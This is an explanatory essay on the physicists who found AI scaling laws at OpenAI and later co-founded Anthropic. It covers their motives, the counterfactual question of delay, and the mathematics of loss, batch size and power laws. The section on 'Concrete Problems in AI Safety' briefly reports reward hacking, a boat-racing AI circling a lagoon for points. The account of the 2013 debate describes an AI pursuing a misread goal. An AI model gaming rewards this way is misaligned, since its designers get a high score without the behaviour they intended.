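# Physicists at OpenAI and Anthropic and the Discovery of AI Scaling Laws

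## The people, the discovery and the question

AI scaling laws are empirical formulas that predict how well an AI model will perform from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. In January 2020, two theoretical physicists and eight co-authors published the best-known set, based on measurements from OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT. Several of the ten then helped build GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, and in 2021 four of them co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals. Some had entered AI partly because they worried about what it might do. Would large language models have come later if these researchers had stayed out of the field?

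Language models already existed when the group began its measurements, so the question is about two specific steps. The first was discovering that performance follows a predictable curve, and the second was deciding to spend far more than usual on a single very large model. The delay for each step is how much later someone would have taken it without these people.

### What the researchers measured

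A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. The model computes its probabilities using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the program predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual token more likely. It repeats this over billions of tokens. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

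Loss measures how badly the model predicts. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one in twenty would have a loss of 3.0. The 2020 models chose among 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a loss of about 10.8. The loss cannot reach zero because the next word in human writing is never fully predictable.

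Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For each token, training uses roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate the corrections, so C ≈ 6 × N × D for one pass through the data. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one pass through 23 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A machine that performs a million billion operations a second would need about two and a half days.

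A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. For loss and model size it has the form L = a × N^(−b), where the exponent b sets how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues found that each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, provided the model had plenty of data. By their fit, a model with a million parameters has a loss of about 4.0. One doubling lowers the loss to 3.8, and a second lowers it to 3.6. After ten doublings, at about a billion parameters, it is about 2.4. The typical probability that the model gives the right token has then risen from 1 in 55 to 1 in 11. Halving the loss takes more than thirteen doublings, or a model over 8,000 times as large.

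Progress at that rate is expensive, but a laboratory can plan for it. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so a laboratory can train a few small models, draw a line through their results and estimate the loss of a larger model before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found such lines for model size, data and compute, some of which held as the quantity grew more than ten-million-fold. The lines were fitted to measurements and were not guaranteed to continue, and they forecast loss rather than any particular skill, such as translation or arithmetic. Even so, anyone arguing for a very large model could show a budget-holder its predicted loss.

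### Who they were

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the research, had both written doctoral theses on holography, the idea in quantum gravity that a theory on the boundary of a region can fully describe what happens inside it. Kaplan earned his doctorate at Harvard and, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, spent the first fifteen years of his career as a theoretical physicist. McCandlish finished his at Stanford in 2017, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Samuel Russel McCandlish*. McCandlish (2012) listed string theory, gravity and the early universe as his interests in *Samuel Russel McCandlish*, a profile for the US Department of Energy's science office. At OpenAI, he was a research lead on the safety team and built a group to study how machine learning scales, according to The Org's *Sam McCandlish*.

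Tom Henighan ran the paper's comparison with LSTMs, an older type of neural network than the Transformer, the 2017 design that the GPT models use. According to his web page, he has a doctorate in physics from Stanford. His graduate research was on phonon spectroscopy, the study of vibrations in solids. The Org lists him on OpenAI's safety team from July 2019.

Dario Amodei, who guided the project, is harder to label. Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD* lists a Princeton doctorate in physics and biophysics, with a thesis on the collective behaviour of neural circuits. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview with the investor Anjney Midha, Amodei described his move from undergraduate physics to graduate school as a move into neuroscience. He qualifies as "physics-trained" if the term means holding a degree in physics or biophysics, regardless of what came later.

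So at least four of the ten authors trained in physics, including both leaders and the senior adviser. The others did much of the building. The table lists the ten authors, then the Anthropic co-founders who were not authors.

| Person | Degree field | Post at the time | Part played | Physics-trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | Physics | Professor at Johns Hopkins; consultant to OpenAI | Co-led the paper; worked on GPT-3; Anthropic co-founder | Yes |
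| Sam McCandlish | Physics | Research lead, OpenAI safety team | Co-led the paper; Anthropic co-founder | Yes |
| Tom Henighan | Physics | OpenAI safety team | LSTM experiments; early Anthropic employee | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Physics and biophysics | Vice president of research, OpenAI | Guided the paper; led work on GPT-2 and GPT-3; Anthropic co-founder | Yes |
| Tom Brown | Computer science, cognitive science | Research engineering lead, OpenAI | Transformer code; Anthropic co-founder | No |
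| Alec Radford | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | Transformer code and text datasets | Unconfirmed |
| Rewon Child | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | Transformer code | Unconfirmed |
| Scott Gray | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | Transformer code | Unconfirmed |
| Jeffrey Wu | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | Text datasets | Unconfirmed |
| Benjamin Chess | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | Text datasets | Unconfirmed |
| Daniela Amodei | English literature | Engineering manager and vice president of people, OpenAI | Anthropic co-founder | No |
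| Jack Clark | English literature | Policy director, OpenAI | Anthropic co-founder | No |
| Christopher Olah | None; left college | Technical staff, OpenAI | Anthropic co-founder | No |
| Ben Mann | Unconfirmed | OpenAI | Worked on GPT-3; at Anthropic from the start | Unconfirmed |

Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* lists the degrees of Brown, Clark and Daniela Amodei, and Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* states that Olah has no degree. The people marked "unconfirmed" in the table may have physics degrees, so four of ten is a minimum.

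Whether Mann counts as a founder is unsettled. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, lists the two Amodeis and five other co-founders. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) also gives the number as seven, and Mann is not among them. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found him in a footnote to the filing, described as "often referred to as a co-founder" but with no say over the founders' controlling share. A company spokesperson maintained that the title was still fair.

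In the 2023 interview, Midha said that four of the first seven co-founders had physics backgrounds. Of the seven people in the filing, only Dario Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish fit that description. The other four are an engineer, two literature graduates and a man without a degree, so the fourth physicist is not on that list unless Midha meant something looser than a degree. He may have counted Mann, or he may have been thinking of Henighan, who says he was one of the company's first employees. No source confirms either guess, and Amodei's reply does not settle the matter because he said only that there were "several" physicists among the founders.

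The four physics-trained authors were not the only people at OpenAI who had studied physics. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, studied it at Caltech before doing a doctorate in computer science, according to Stanford HAI's *John Schulman*.

### Timeline, 2014 to 2021

- 2014: Dario Amodei leaves academic biology for a speech-recognition group at Baidu, the Chinese search company.
- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce the founding of OpenAI.
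- 2016: Amodei joins OpenAI, by Mint's dating, after a year at Google Brain, an AI research group at Google.
- 2017: Researchers at Google publish the Transformer.
- June 2018: OpenAI releases the first GPT model.
- 2018: Brown returns to OpenAI after a spell at Google DeepMind, as Mint reports.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.
- 2019: Kaplan works for OpenAI as a research consultant.
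- January 2020: Kaplan, McCandlish and their co-authors publish the scaling laws.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the paper on GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.
- December 2020: Amodei and six others leave OpenAI, according to Mint.
- January 2021: The departing group founds Anthropic.

### Three versions of absence

"Stayed out of AI" can mean several things, and the likely delay differs from one to the next.

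Suppose the four physicists had never entered the field. Each had other work they could have done. Kaplan held a professorship. Amodei had been at Stanford's medical school, using mass spectrometry to look for signs of cancer. McCandlish had a postdoctoral fellowship at Boston University in a theoretical physics collaboration, and Henighan could have continued his spectroscopy. Without them, OpenAI would have lacked the people who led the scaling study and its analysis, as well as the executive who set its research direction. It would still have had Radford, Brown, Child, Gray, Wu and Chess, who between them wrote the Transformer code and assembled the text. Child's personal page, *Rewon Child*, lists GPT-2, GPT-3 and the Sparse Transformer, a variant of the design for long sequences, among his work at OpenAI. The delay would then depend on how soon one of these colleagues, or someone at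 another laboratory, would have drawn the same lines and trusted them enough to act.

The same people could also have entered AI for ordinary reasons, such as curiosity or pay, and worked for other employers. Several did work elsewhere: Amodei had already worked for Baidu and Google, Olah had spent three years at Google Brain, and Brown had moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and back. In that case, the field would have kept their abilities but lost the combination of Kaplan and McCandlish working on the same problem, with a research chief who wanted the answer and a laboratory willing to pay for the next model. If the discovery depended on that combination, it could have come as late as if they had never entered AI. But if their talent was enough, there might have been no delay, and an employer with more chips than OpenAI could even have made the discovery sooner.

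In the remaining version, the four are at OpenAI and have the curves, but refuse to scale the models up. The effect depends almost entirely on whether they publish. Any other laboratory could use a published curve to estimate roughly how much a larger model would improve for the money spent, even if the four refused to build one. The delay would then last only until another team with enough money read the paper and believed it. If they had kept the curves to themselves, outsiders would have been in about the same position as without the four. Colleagues inside OpenAI would still have known the results, and could have gone ahead over their objections or taken the results to a new employer. Amodei's position gave him more power to prevent that than the others had. Kaplan, a consultant with a university post, could have declined to take part, but he could hardly have stopped anyone else.

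## How they came to AI, and how far concern about risk drew them

If fear of AI drew the four physics-trained authors to the field, then the people who spent years warning about AI helped bring about the scaling laws, and without those warnings the four might have stayed out of the field. If they came out of curiosity, friendship or for the pay, they would probably have entered it anyway, though perhaps at other laboratories.

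The best evidence of why someone moved into AI dates from before the move, when they did not know how things would turn out and had no record to defend. Later statements are weaker because people tend to remember the reasons that fit what they went on to do, and they choose which reasons to mention according to who is listening. Anthropic's founders also have a stake in saying that worry about risk came first, since their company presents itself as the careful one. *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that people who want to have an impact can easily convince themselves that their own line of work makes AI safer, and that such reasoning was common inside AI companies. The essay also credits safety researchers with thinking about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of similar size.

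A later statement is more credible when it doesn't benefit the speaker. For example, the founder of a safety-minded company gains little by saying he came to AI because he was bored.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei has publicly explained his move into AI at least three times. Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). Amodei also spoke about the move to Midha in 2023 and to a journalist for Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025).

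| Account | Audience | Why he moved into AI | Place of danger in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin, July 2017 | People choosing a career for its social effect | He wanted to understand intelligence, and building parts of it seemed better than studying the messy brain | A second reason to work on AI, after the benefits |
| Amodei and Midha, September 2023 | Start-up founders | Moore's law and Ray Kurzweil's books convinced him that AI was going somewhere | None |
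| Big Technology, July 2025 | Readers of a technology newsletter | Biology was too complex for human researchers, and AI could do the work of thousands of them | An interest that began later, at Google |

Amodei told Midha that he read Kurzweil near the end of his undergraduate degree. Kurzweil, an inventor and author, used trends such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to predict machines as intelligent as people. Amodei said he did not know how to work on AI and was not excited by the support vector machine, the leading method of the day. Neuroscience was the closest he could get to studying an intelligence.

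Big Technology gives a different reason for the turn to biology. Amodei's father died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness, and Amodei moved his graduate work at Princeton from theoretical physics to human disease. The illness had killed half its patients, but within four years a new treatment allowed doctors to cure 95 percent of cases. The two explanations are compatible, but Amodei gave each to an audience it suited. He told the start-up founders about an exponential trend. By 2025 critics were calling him a "doomer" who wanted to slow AI down, and he answered that his father had died because science had not moved fast enough.

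Amodei did not say in any of the three accounts that he entered the field out of fear. Even when speaking to Wiblin's listeners, who would have welcomed that answer, he began with the benefits. He argued that human intelligence had produced sanitation, medicine and flight, so a machine that matched or exceeded it could do far more, perhaps ending disease. He gave the chance that AI might go badly as a further reason to work on it, because people could reduce that risk.

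His work in physics was already close to the study of intelligence. He told Wiblin that he applied models from statistical physics, which explains how large-scale behaviour arises from many interacting parts, to the brain. He also used techniques from physics and electronics to make the measurements that would test those models. In Michael Berry's laboratory at Princeton he studied the retina, where a researcher could hope to follow every cell in a complete network. He found the existing instruments inadequate and co-invented a better sensor. At Stanford he then studied proteins in and around tumours. According to Big Technology, he concluded there that the problem needed hundreds or thousands of researchers, and he began experimenting with machine learning.

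Amodei considered founding a company, then leaned towards Google. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher with a $100 million budget from Baidu, approached him, and he applied. Ng's team was unsure what to do with a candidate whose background seemed to be in biology, but Greg Diamos, an early member, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014. He helped lead work on Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system, and saw its performance improve smoothly as the models grew. Baidu wanted a good programmer for commercial work, so this step in his career did not require any concern about risk.

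Amodei had nonetheless been thinking about risk for some time. On 27 October 2013, a year before he joined Baidu, he took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make such systems safe. MIRI (2014) published a summary and a 62-page edited transcript the following January, so the conversation is often dated 2014. The other participants were MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser; Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. MIRI described Amodei, Karnofsky and Steinhardt as members of the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

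According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept complaining to one another about MIRI's strategy. So Amodei was already interested in the subject before the meeting, and he came as a critic of MIRI's approach.

Much of the argument concerned an example of Yudkowsky's in which programmers build an AI that makes people happy. At first it can do so only by making them smile, but once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers the universe in smiling faces. Amodei found this implausible. He argued that the machine would need a detailed understanding of what causes human happiness to make people smile, and that it would be strange for programmers to give such a crude goal to such a sophisticated system. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference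 between a smile and happiness. The programmers would be the ones who misunderstood, because they had watched it behave well thousands of times and inferred the wrong goal.

Amodei also suggested that an AI with serious flaws would probably misunderstand the world too, so many of the systems that might end the world would fail before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI can work without being safe. Amodei doubted that systems resembling neural networks were dangerous merely because nobody could see inside them. He was also more optimistic than Yudkowsky about politics, and thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind a safety problem. He pointed out that NASA took the risk of asteroid strikes seriously, and said that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had for a time held back from funding synthetic biology on safety grounds.

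A year before he entered the field, Amodei knew the case for AI danger well enough to dispute it in detail, and he rejected some of its central claims. He therefore probably didn't join a speech-recognition group out of fear of AI. The transcript also shows that his interest in safety began before he worked at Google, not while he was there, as Big Technology reports.

Amodei turned the interest into research at Google. As the Baidu group broke up in disputes over control, Elon Musk invited him to the dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park that led to OpenAI. Amodei considered joining but was unsure about such a new organisation, and went to Google Brain instead. There he and Christopher Olah began *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and recruited Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané as co-authors.

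He told Wiblin that he had followed the AI safety community for some time and disliked how abstractly it discussed its subject. His experience with speech recognition suggested a more practical approach. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could understand Americans perfectly and fail badly with a British or Indian accent, and it would fail without warning. The paper set out five ways in which a learning system could go wrong, and Amodei described four of them in the interview:

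- Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In a boat-racing game, an AI found that it could collect more points by circling a small lagoon than by finishing the race.
- Negative side effects arise because a goal mentions only a few things, which leaves the system free to damage everything else.
- Scalable supervision is the problem of guiding a system that takes far more actions than any person has time to check.
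- Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use, as with the unfamiliar accents.

Each problem has a mild form in existing systems and a severe one in an imagined future system. For example, an AI that learned to act in a simulation might do great harm when first used in the real world. Researchers could therefore start experiments immediately and, Amodei hoped, apply the lessons to stronger systems later. In 2013 he and Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky that a plain English description of a safety problem was enough to get academics working on it, and their paper was a description of that kind.

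In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders that Anthropic released in 2024, Amodei joked that he wrote the paper to put off some other project. Another speaker, evidently Olah, called it almost a political project. He had spoken to about twenty researchers at Google Brain to build support, and the authors wanted credible names from several institutions so that other researchers would take safety seriously. He no longer thought the paper had picked the right problems. But the effort to build support suggests that both men saw the work as more than a diversion, even before Amodei went to OpenAI.

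Dario Amodei moved to OpenAI in July 2016. His sister Daniela had introduced him to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder who had been her boss at the payments company Stripe, and had told Brockman that Dario was the smartest person she knew. A year later Amodei told Wiblin that he had joined because OpenAI had very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside current AI research. By then he was running the safety team, which consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third member due within weeks. The whole laboratory had about 55 people. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) introduced him that November as OpenAI's team lead for safety research. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk (2017) explained that he had sought Amodei out because Amodei was both a machine-learning researcher and worried about AI risk.

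His views in 2017 were more cautious than in 2013, though still much less so than Yudkowsky's. He saw no reason in principle why an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to match people across most kinds of thinking, could not destroy humanity. He disagreed with those at MIRI who thought this the likely outcome, and guessed there might be a better than even chance that people would see how to make such systems safe as they got closer to building them. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

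There is evidence from before Amodei joined OpenAI that concern about risk drew him there. He did not give this reason until a year after he joined, but he had published a safety paper before he arrived, and he then took a safety job. For his earlier move into AI, there is evidence that he was interested in risk, but none that this was why he made the move.

### Jared Kaplan

Kaplan worked on particle physics, including the physics of the Large Hadron Collider, and then on cosmology and string theory. In a talk after the founding of Anthropic, transcribed by CEOInterviews, he said that he grew frustrated and a little bored because physics was not moving quickly enough. Friends told him that AI was becoming important, but he did not believe them, because people had been working on it for fifty years and he, like Amodei, did not find support vector machines exciting.

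Kaplan's answer in the founders' conversation was shorter. He said he had been in physics for a long time, got bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Another speaker remembered that Amodei had talked him into it. Amodei said he never made an explicit pitch, but kept showing Kaplan results from AI models and pointing out how general they were until Kaplan agreed. The two had been friends since graduate school, when, as Kaplan recalled, Amodei had a scheme for doing science in a way that served the public. Kaplan had been a professor for about six years when he moved to AI.

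Kaplan also said in a 2023 interview, according to CEOInterviews' *Jared Kaplan*, that fundamental questions about the universe, intelligence and the mind had drawn him to AI. All these statements date from long after the event, but they agree with one another, and none of them makes a company that sells itself on safety look better. The remark about boredom came in a joking exchange between old friends, but he said much the same to an audience of strangers.

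Kaplan spoke about making AI go well when he explained why he helped to found Anthropic. He had become convinced that AI's impact was growing very steeply, and he wanted to build an institution with people he trusted. He decided this in 2020 or 2021, after the scaling laws and GPT-3. The founder who described coming to AI from physics, almost certainly Kaplan, also remembered discussing "Concrete Problems" with Amodei in the early days, so he had probably heard the arguments about risk by the time he was working on AI. His risk motive belongs in the "afterwards only" class, and it explains why he left OpenAI but little about why he first went there.

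### Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan

McCandlish came to OpenAI through the same circle of friends. In the founders' conversation Kaplan said, "I think I helped recruit Sam." Another founder, who seems from context to be McCandlish, then recalled a talk with someone, presumably Amodei, who said he had built a good "bubble" at OpenAI and now wanted Tom back. Tom was probably Brown, who had left for Google Brain, where he worked with Olah, and returned to OpenAI in 2018. If so, that talk took place before Brown's return, and McCandlish was deciding whether to take a postdoctoral fellowship in theoretical physics or join a small group of people he liked.

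The founders also described how one of them visited the office shortly before he started working with Amodei. Amodei told him everything he knew about AI, probably including how many parameters the models had and how many neurons the brain has, and the visitor left thinking it was "much more serious" than he had realised. The published transcripts do not reliably identify the visitor, though McCandlish is a good candidate. If it was him, he got his sense that AI was serious from the person who was bringing him in. By "serious" he could as easily have meant powerful as dangerous.

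Both men worked on OpenAI's safety team, which is consistent with concern about risk but does not establish it. OpenAI studied scaling on that team, so a physicist who only wanted to measure how neural networks behave would have ended up there too. One founder explained that Amodei's team took up scaling because it thought forecasting AI's progress would help persuade others to take safety seriously.

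Henighan joined OpenAI in July 2019, five months after it announced GPT-2. By then public results showed that language models were improving quickly, so a physicist could have become interested in them without a private briefing or a theory of catastrophe. It is not known what he and McCandlish thought about the dangers before they joined, so neither can be graded on how far concern about risk drew him.

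### John Schulman

Schulman, the OpenAI founder who had studied physics before computer science, took the most conventional route. His first recorded involvement with AI risk was co-authoring "Concrete Problems" in 2016, after he had chosen his field and shortly after he had helped found OpenAI. *What just happened?* describes him as sympathetic enough to safety to co-author the paper, though most of his work was on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. He had some concern about risk, but there is no sign that it led him into AI.

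### Would they have come anyway?

Amodei would very probably have gone into AI even without concern about risk. He wanted to understand intelligence and speed up biology, and the group that first hired him was looking for programming talent. It is harder to judge how much pay influenced him. None of the accounts mentions it as a reason, but people seldom do, whatever part it played. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that he had no interest in getting rich from artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI was then a nonprofit. According to Big Technology, he left academia partly because companies could afford the research.

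It is less certain that he would have chosen OpenAI without the wish to work on safety. He would still have had a reason to leave Google, where, according to Big Technology, he spent ten months stuck in bureaucracy, and OpenAI's talented researchers would still have attracted him. But he might have stayed at Google or gone to DeepMind, which he considered very similar to OpenAI in its research and its attention to safety. If he had joined OpenAI as an ordinary researcher, he would have had no reason to start the safety team that did the scaling work.

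That matters because the others came to AI through Amodei. Kaplan followed his friend's results, and McCandlish followed Kaplan. Their friendship could have drawn Kaplan to another employer just as easily, so if Amodei had stayed at Google, Kaplan might have become a consultant there. Concern about risk probably had more effect on where these physicists worked, and on their group's purpose, than on whether they entered the field. Without that concern, the likely result is the second of the three versions of absence, in which the same people work on AI for ordinary reasons and may never form the same team.

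A sceptic could reply that the concern made even less difference than this, because Amodei's idea of safety work was so close to ordinary research. He told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow AI down and that his work might speed it up, though probably only a little. He said that OpenAI as an institution believed that people who want to make AI safe have to work at its forefront. Anyone who believes this will take much the same job as a colleague who simply wants to build powerful systems. By 2019, he wanted stronger language models partly so that people could discuss human values with them, according to a remark quoted in *What just happened?* and reported in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

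The clearest case of someone drawn to OpenAI by concern about risk is an engineer rather than a physicist. In the founders' conversation, a former start-up engineer, apparently Brown, remembered asking his advisers in 2016 how he could help with AI safety when he was not great at mathematics. Some told him he would need to be extremely good at decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, and others doubted that powerful AI was coming at all. He hesitated for about six months, then wrote to people at OpenAI, who told him he could help by doing engineering. This too is a recollection from years later, by a man with a share in Anthropic. If it is accurate, the physicists might still have come to AI without the warnings about it, but one of the engineers who wrote the code for their experiments might not have.

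## What training in physics contributed

The physicists who joined OpenAI may have brought skills that machine learning lacked, or they may simply have been able people who entered a young field at a good time. If discovering the scaling laws required a physicist's way of working, only people with similar training could have replaced these four, but many more could have done so if it required only talent and the freedom to pursue the research.

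### Habits from physics

At a start-up event in June 2025, Kaplan credited his training in physics, saying that physicists learn to look at the big picture and ask very basic questions, and that he had approached AI the same way.

Physicists try to measure a quantity over as wide a range as they can, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. Comparing a model with one twice its size reveals little about the shape of the trend, but measuring across a millionfold range rules out most other shapes. Logarithmic axes fit such a range on one page because each step multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it.

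Physicists look for a simple law before they know the mechanism. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the rule that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Astronomers could use it for almost seventy years before Newton explained it. Physicists also expect most details not to matter. The pressure of a thin gas depends on its temperature and on how many molecules are in a given space, and hardly at all on their shape. A researcher who takes the same attitude towards neural networks asks what can change in the design without changing the result.

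Other sciences share these habits, and a physicist needs more than habits to work on AI. In 2019 Kaplan wrote *Notes on Contemporary Machine Learning for Physicists*, lecture notes for physicists moving into machine learning as he had. He advised readers who found the subject confusing to remember that it is curve fitting with a very large number of parameters. The mathematics he covered was probability, statistics, information theory and optimisation (here, finding the parameter values with the lowest loss). A physics course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) listed the notes alongside the standard machine-learning textbooks. The notes use an ordinary statistical framework, so they are better evidence that a physicist could learn the field quickly than that physics held something the field had missed.

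### An early result on batch size

The habits are easier to see in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, which three of the four physicists, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, published in December 2018, thirteen months before the scaling laws. Kaplan already listed OpenAI as an affiliation alongside Johns Hopkins. The three worked with the OpenAI team that was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. They wanted to predict how many examples a model can usefully learn from at once.

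At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then uses the gradient to adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. A laboratory with many chips can divide a large batch among them and finish in fewer steps, but beyond some size the extra examples stop helping. In 2018 researchers mostly found that size by trial and error. It was over a million examples for the Dota program but only thousands or tens of thousands for image recognition, and nobody could explain the difference. For several years, researchers had trained image classifiers and Atari-playing programs on much smaller batches than they could have used.

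The explanation starts from the fact that a batch gives only an estimate of the gradient. Let G be the gradient averaged over all possible data. Single examples give gradients that scatter around G, and the scatter in each parameter has a variance. The gradient noise scale is the sum of those variances divided by the squared length of G:

B_noise = (sum of the variances) / |G|²

Suppose a model has two parameters and a true gradient of (3, 4), whose squared length is 9 + 16 = 25. If the two components of single-example gradients have variances of 100 and 150, the noise scale is (100 + 150) / 25 = 10. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the variance by B, so the noise is ten times the signal with one example, equal to it with ten, and a hundredth of it with 1,000.

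The next step is to work out how far one update can lower the loss. Assume that the loss curves equally in every direction, with curvature h. An update of size ε then changes the loss, on average, by

−ε|G|² + ½ε²h|G|²(1 + B_noise/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the loss from overshooting, which noise makes worse. The best step size is ε = (1/h) / (1 + B_noise/B). At that step size, the improvement is the largest possible improvement divided by (1 + B_noise/B). Small batches therefore require small steps. A batch much larger than the noise scale achieves nearly all of the possible improvement, so doubling it adds almost nothing.

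If each step achieves only that fraction of the best possible progress, the number of steps S has to rise to compensate. With S_min as the number needed with unlimited batches,

S = S_min × (1 + B_noise/B)

The number of examples processed, E, is the batch size times the number of steps, or S_min × (B + B_noise). It is smallest for very small batches, where it approaches E_min = S_min × B_noise. Dividing each quantity by its minimum and subtracting one leaves B_noise/B for the steps and B/B_noise for the examples. Their product is always one:

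(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

When the batch size equals the noise scale, both brackets equal one, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. McCandlish and colleagues called E_min/S_min the critical batch size. The table shows an invented case with a noise scale of 500 and a minimum of 1,000 steps.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
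|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11,000 | 550,000 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,100 | 5,500,000 |

Training steps run one after another, so the number of steps determines how long training takes, while the number of examples determines how much computing it uses. Increasing the batch size from 50 to 500 examples makes training more than five times as fast and uses less than twice as much computing. Increasing it from 500 to 5,000 cuts training time by less than half and uses five and a half times as much computing.

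The derivation is rough because, in real networks, the curvature differs between directions and the noise scale grows during training. The researchers conceded that the derivation rested on "many unfounded assumptions", but they kept the formula, averaged its value over whole training runs, and tested it. For most tasks, they trained models at many batch sizes, tuned the step size separately for each, and counted the steps and examples needed to reach a given performance. They then compared the resulting critical batch size with the noise scale, which a researcher can measure during a single run.

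| Task | Noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 900 | 200 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4,000 | 500 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,000 | 900 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Reconstructing house numbers (autoencoder) | 2 | 40 |
| Generating house numbers (variational autoencoder) | 10 | 200 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word), in tokens | 150,000 | 100,000 |
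| Atari games, in frames | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota, one against one, in frames | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota, five against five, in frames | 24,000,000 | Over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

The critical batch size varied by a factor of about 200,000, from 40 images to at least 8 million game frames, although the top figure comes from the batch size the Dota team was using and not from a full set of runs. The noise scale rose with the critical batch size across that range. It predicted the critical batch size for text to within a factor of 1.5, but its predictions were too low by a factor of 20 for the two models that reconstructed or generated images of house numbers. The paper offers no explanation for such differences. A physicist may accept a rule that is often wrong by a factor of five or ten if it works across five orders of magnitude, but someone tuning one image classifier would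 learn more by trying a few batch sizes.

The paper also gives a good example of ignoring details. The researchers trained LSTMs, an older type of network, in three sizes and found that the noise scale was about the same at equal loss. Larger models ended with a larger noise scale only because they reached a lower loss. The physics is most explicit in the "temperature" of training, which for small batches is roughly the step size divided by the batch size. The analogy treats loss as energy, so the loss varies over a wider range in a run at a higher temperature. The theory predicted that the noise scale would be inversely proportional to temperature. When the researchers cut the temperature to a sixteenth partway through a run, the noise scale rose sixteenfold, and it fell back after they restored the original settings.

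It is less clear that only physicists could have done this work. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that others had already used versions of the noise scale to choose batch sizes, linked temperature to batch size, and derived a similar formula for the speed-up. Another group published a large empirical study of batch size at about the same time. McCandlish and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano, a computer scientist on Amodei's safety team, for the initial ideas, and described their own contribution as a simple model connecting noise to training speed and systematic measurements across many tasks.

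### Why the curves are power laws

The scaling laws of 2020, like Kepler's rule, described a measured pattern without explaining it. Three months after they were published, Kaplan and Sharma, a colleague in the Johns Hopkins physics department, proposed an explanation. Their paper, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), derived the exponent from the number of independent ways in which the data vary.

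A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but real photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as lighting, angle and subject. The number of ways they vary is the intrinsic dimension, d, and the surface they lie on is the data manifold. Sharma and Kaplan proposed that a neural network finds this surface and divides it into small regions, with a simple approximation in each. A larger network can divide the surface into more regions.

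Imagine dividing a d-dimensional cube into N small cubes of side s. Halving the side takes 2^d times as many cubes, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat slope within each cube, its error there is proportional to s², because the slope accounts for everything except the curvature. The loss depends on the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴, which gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

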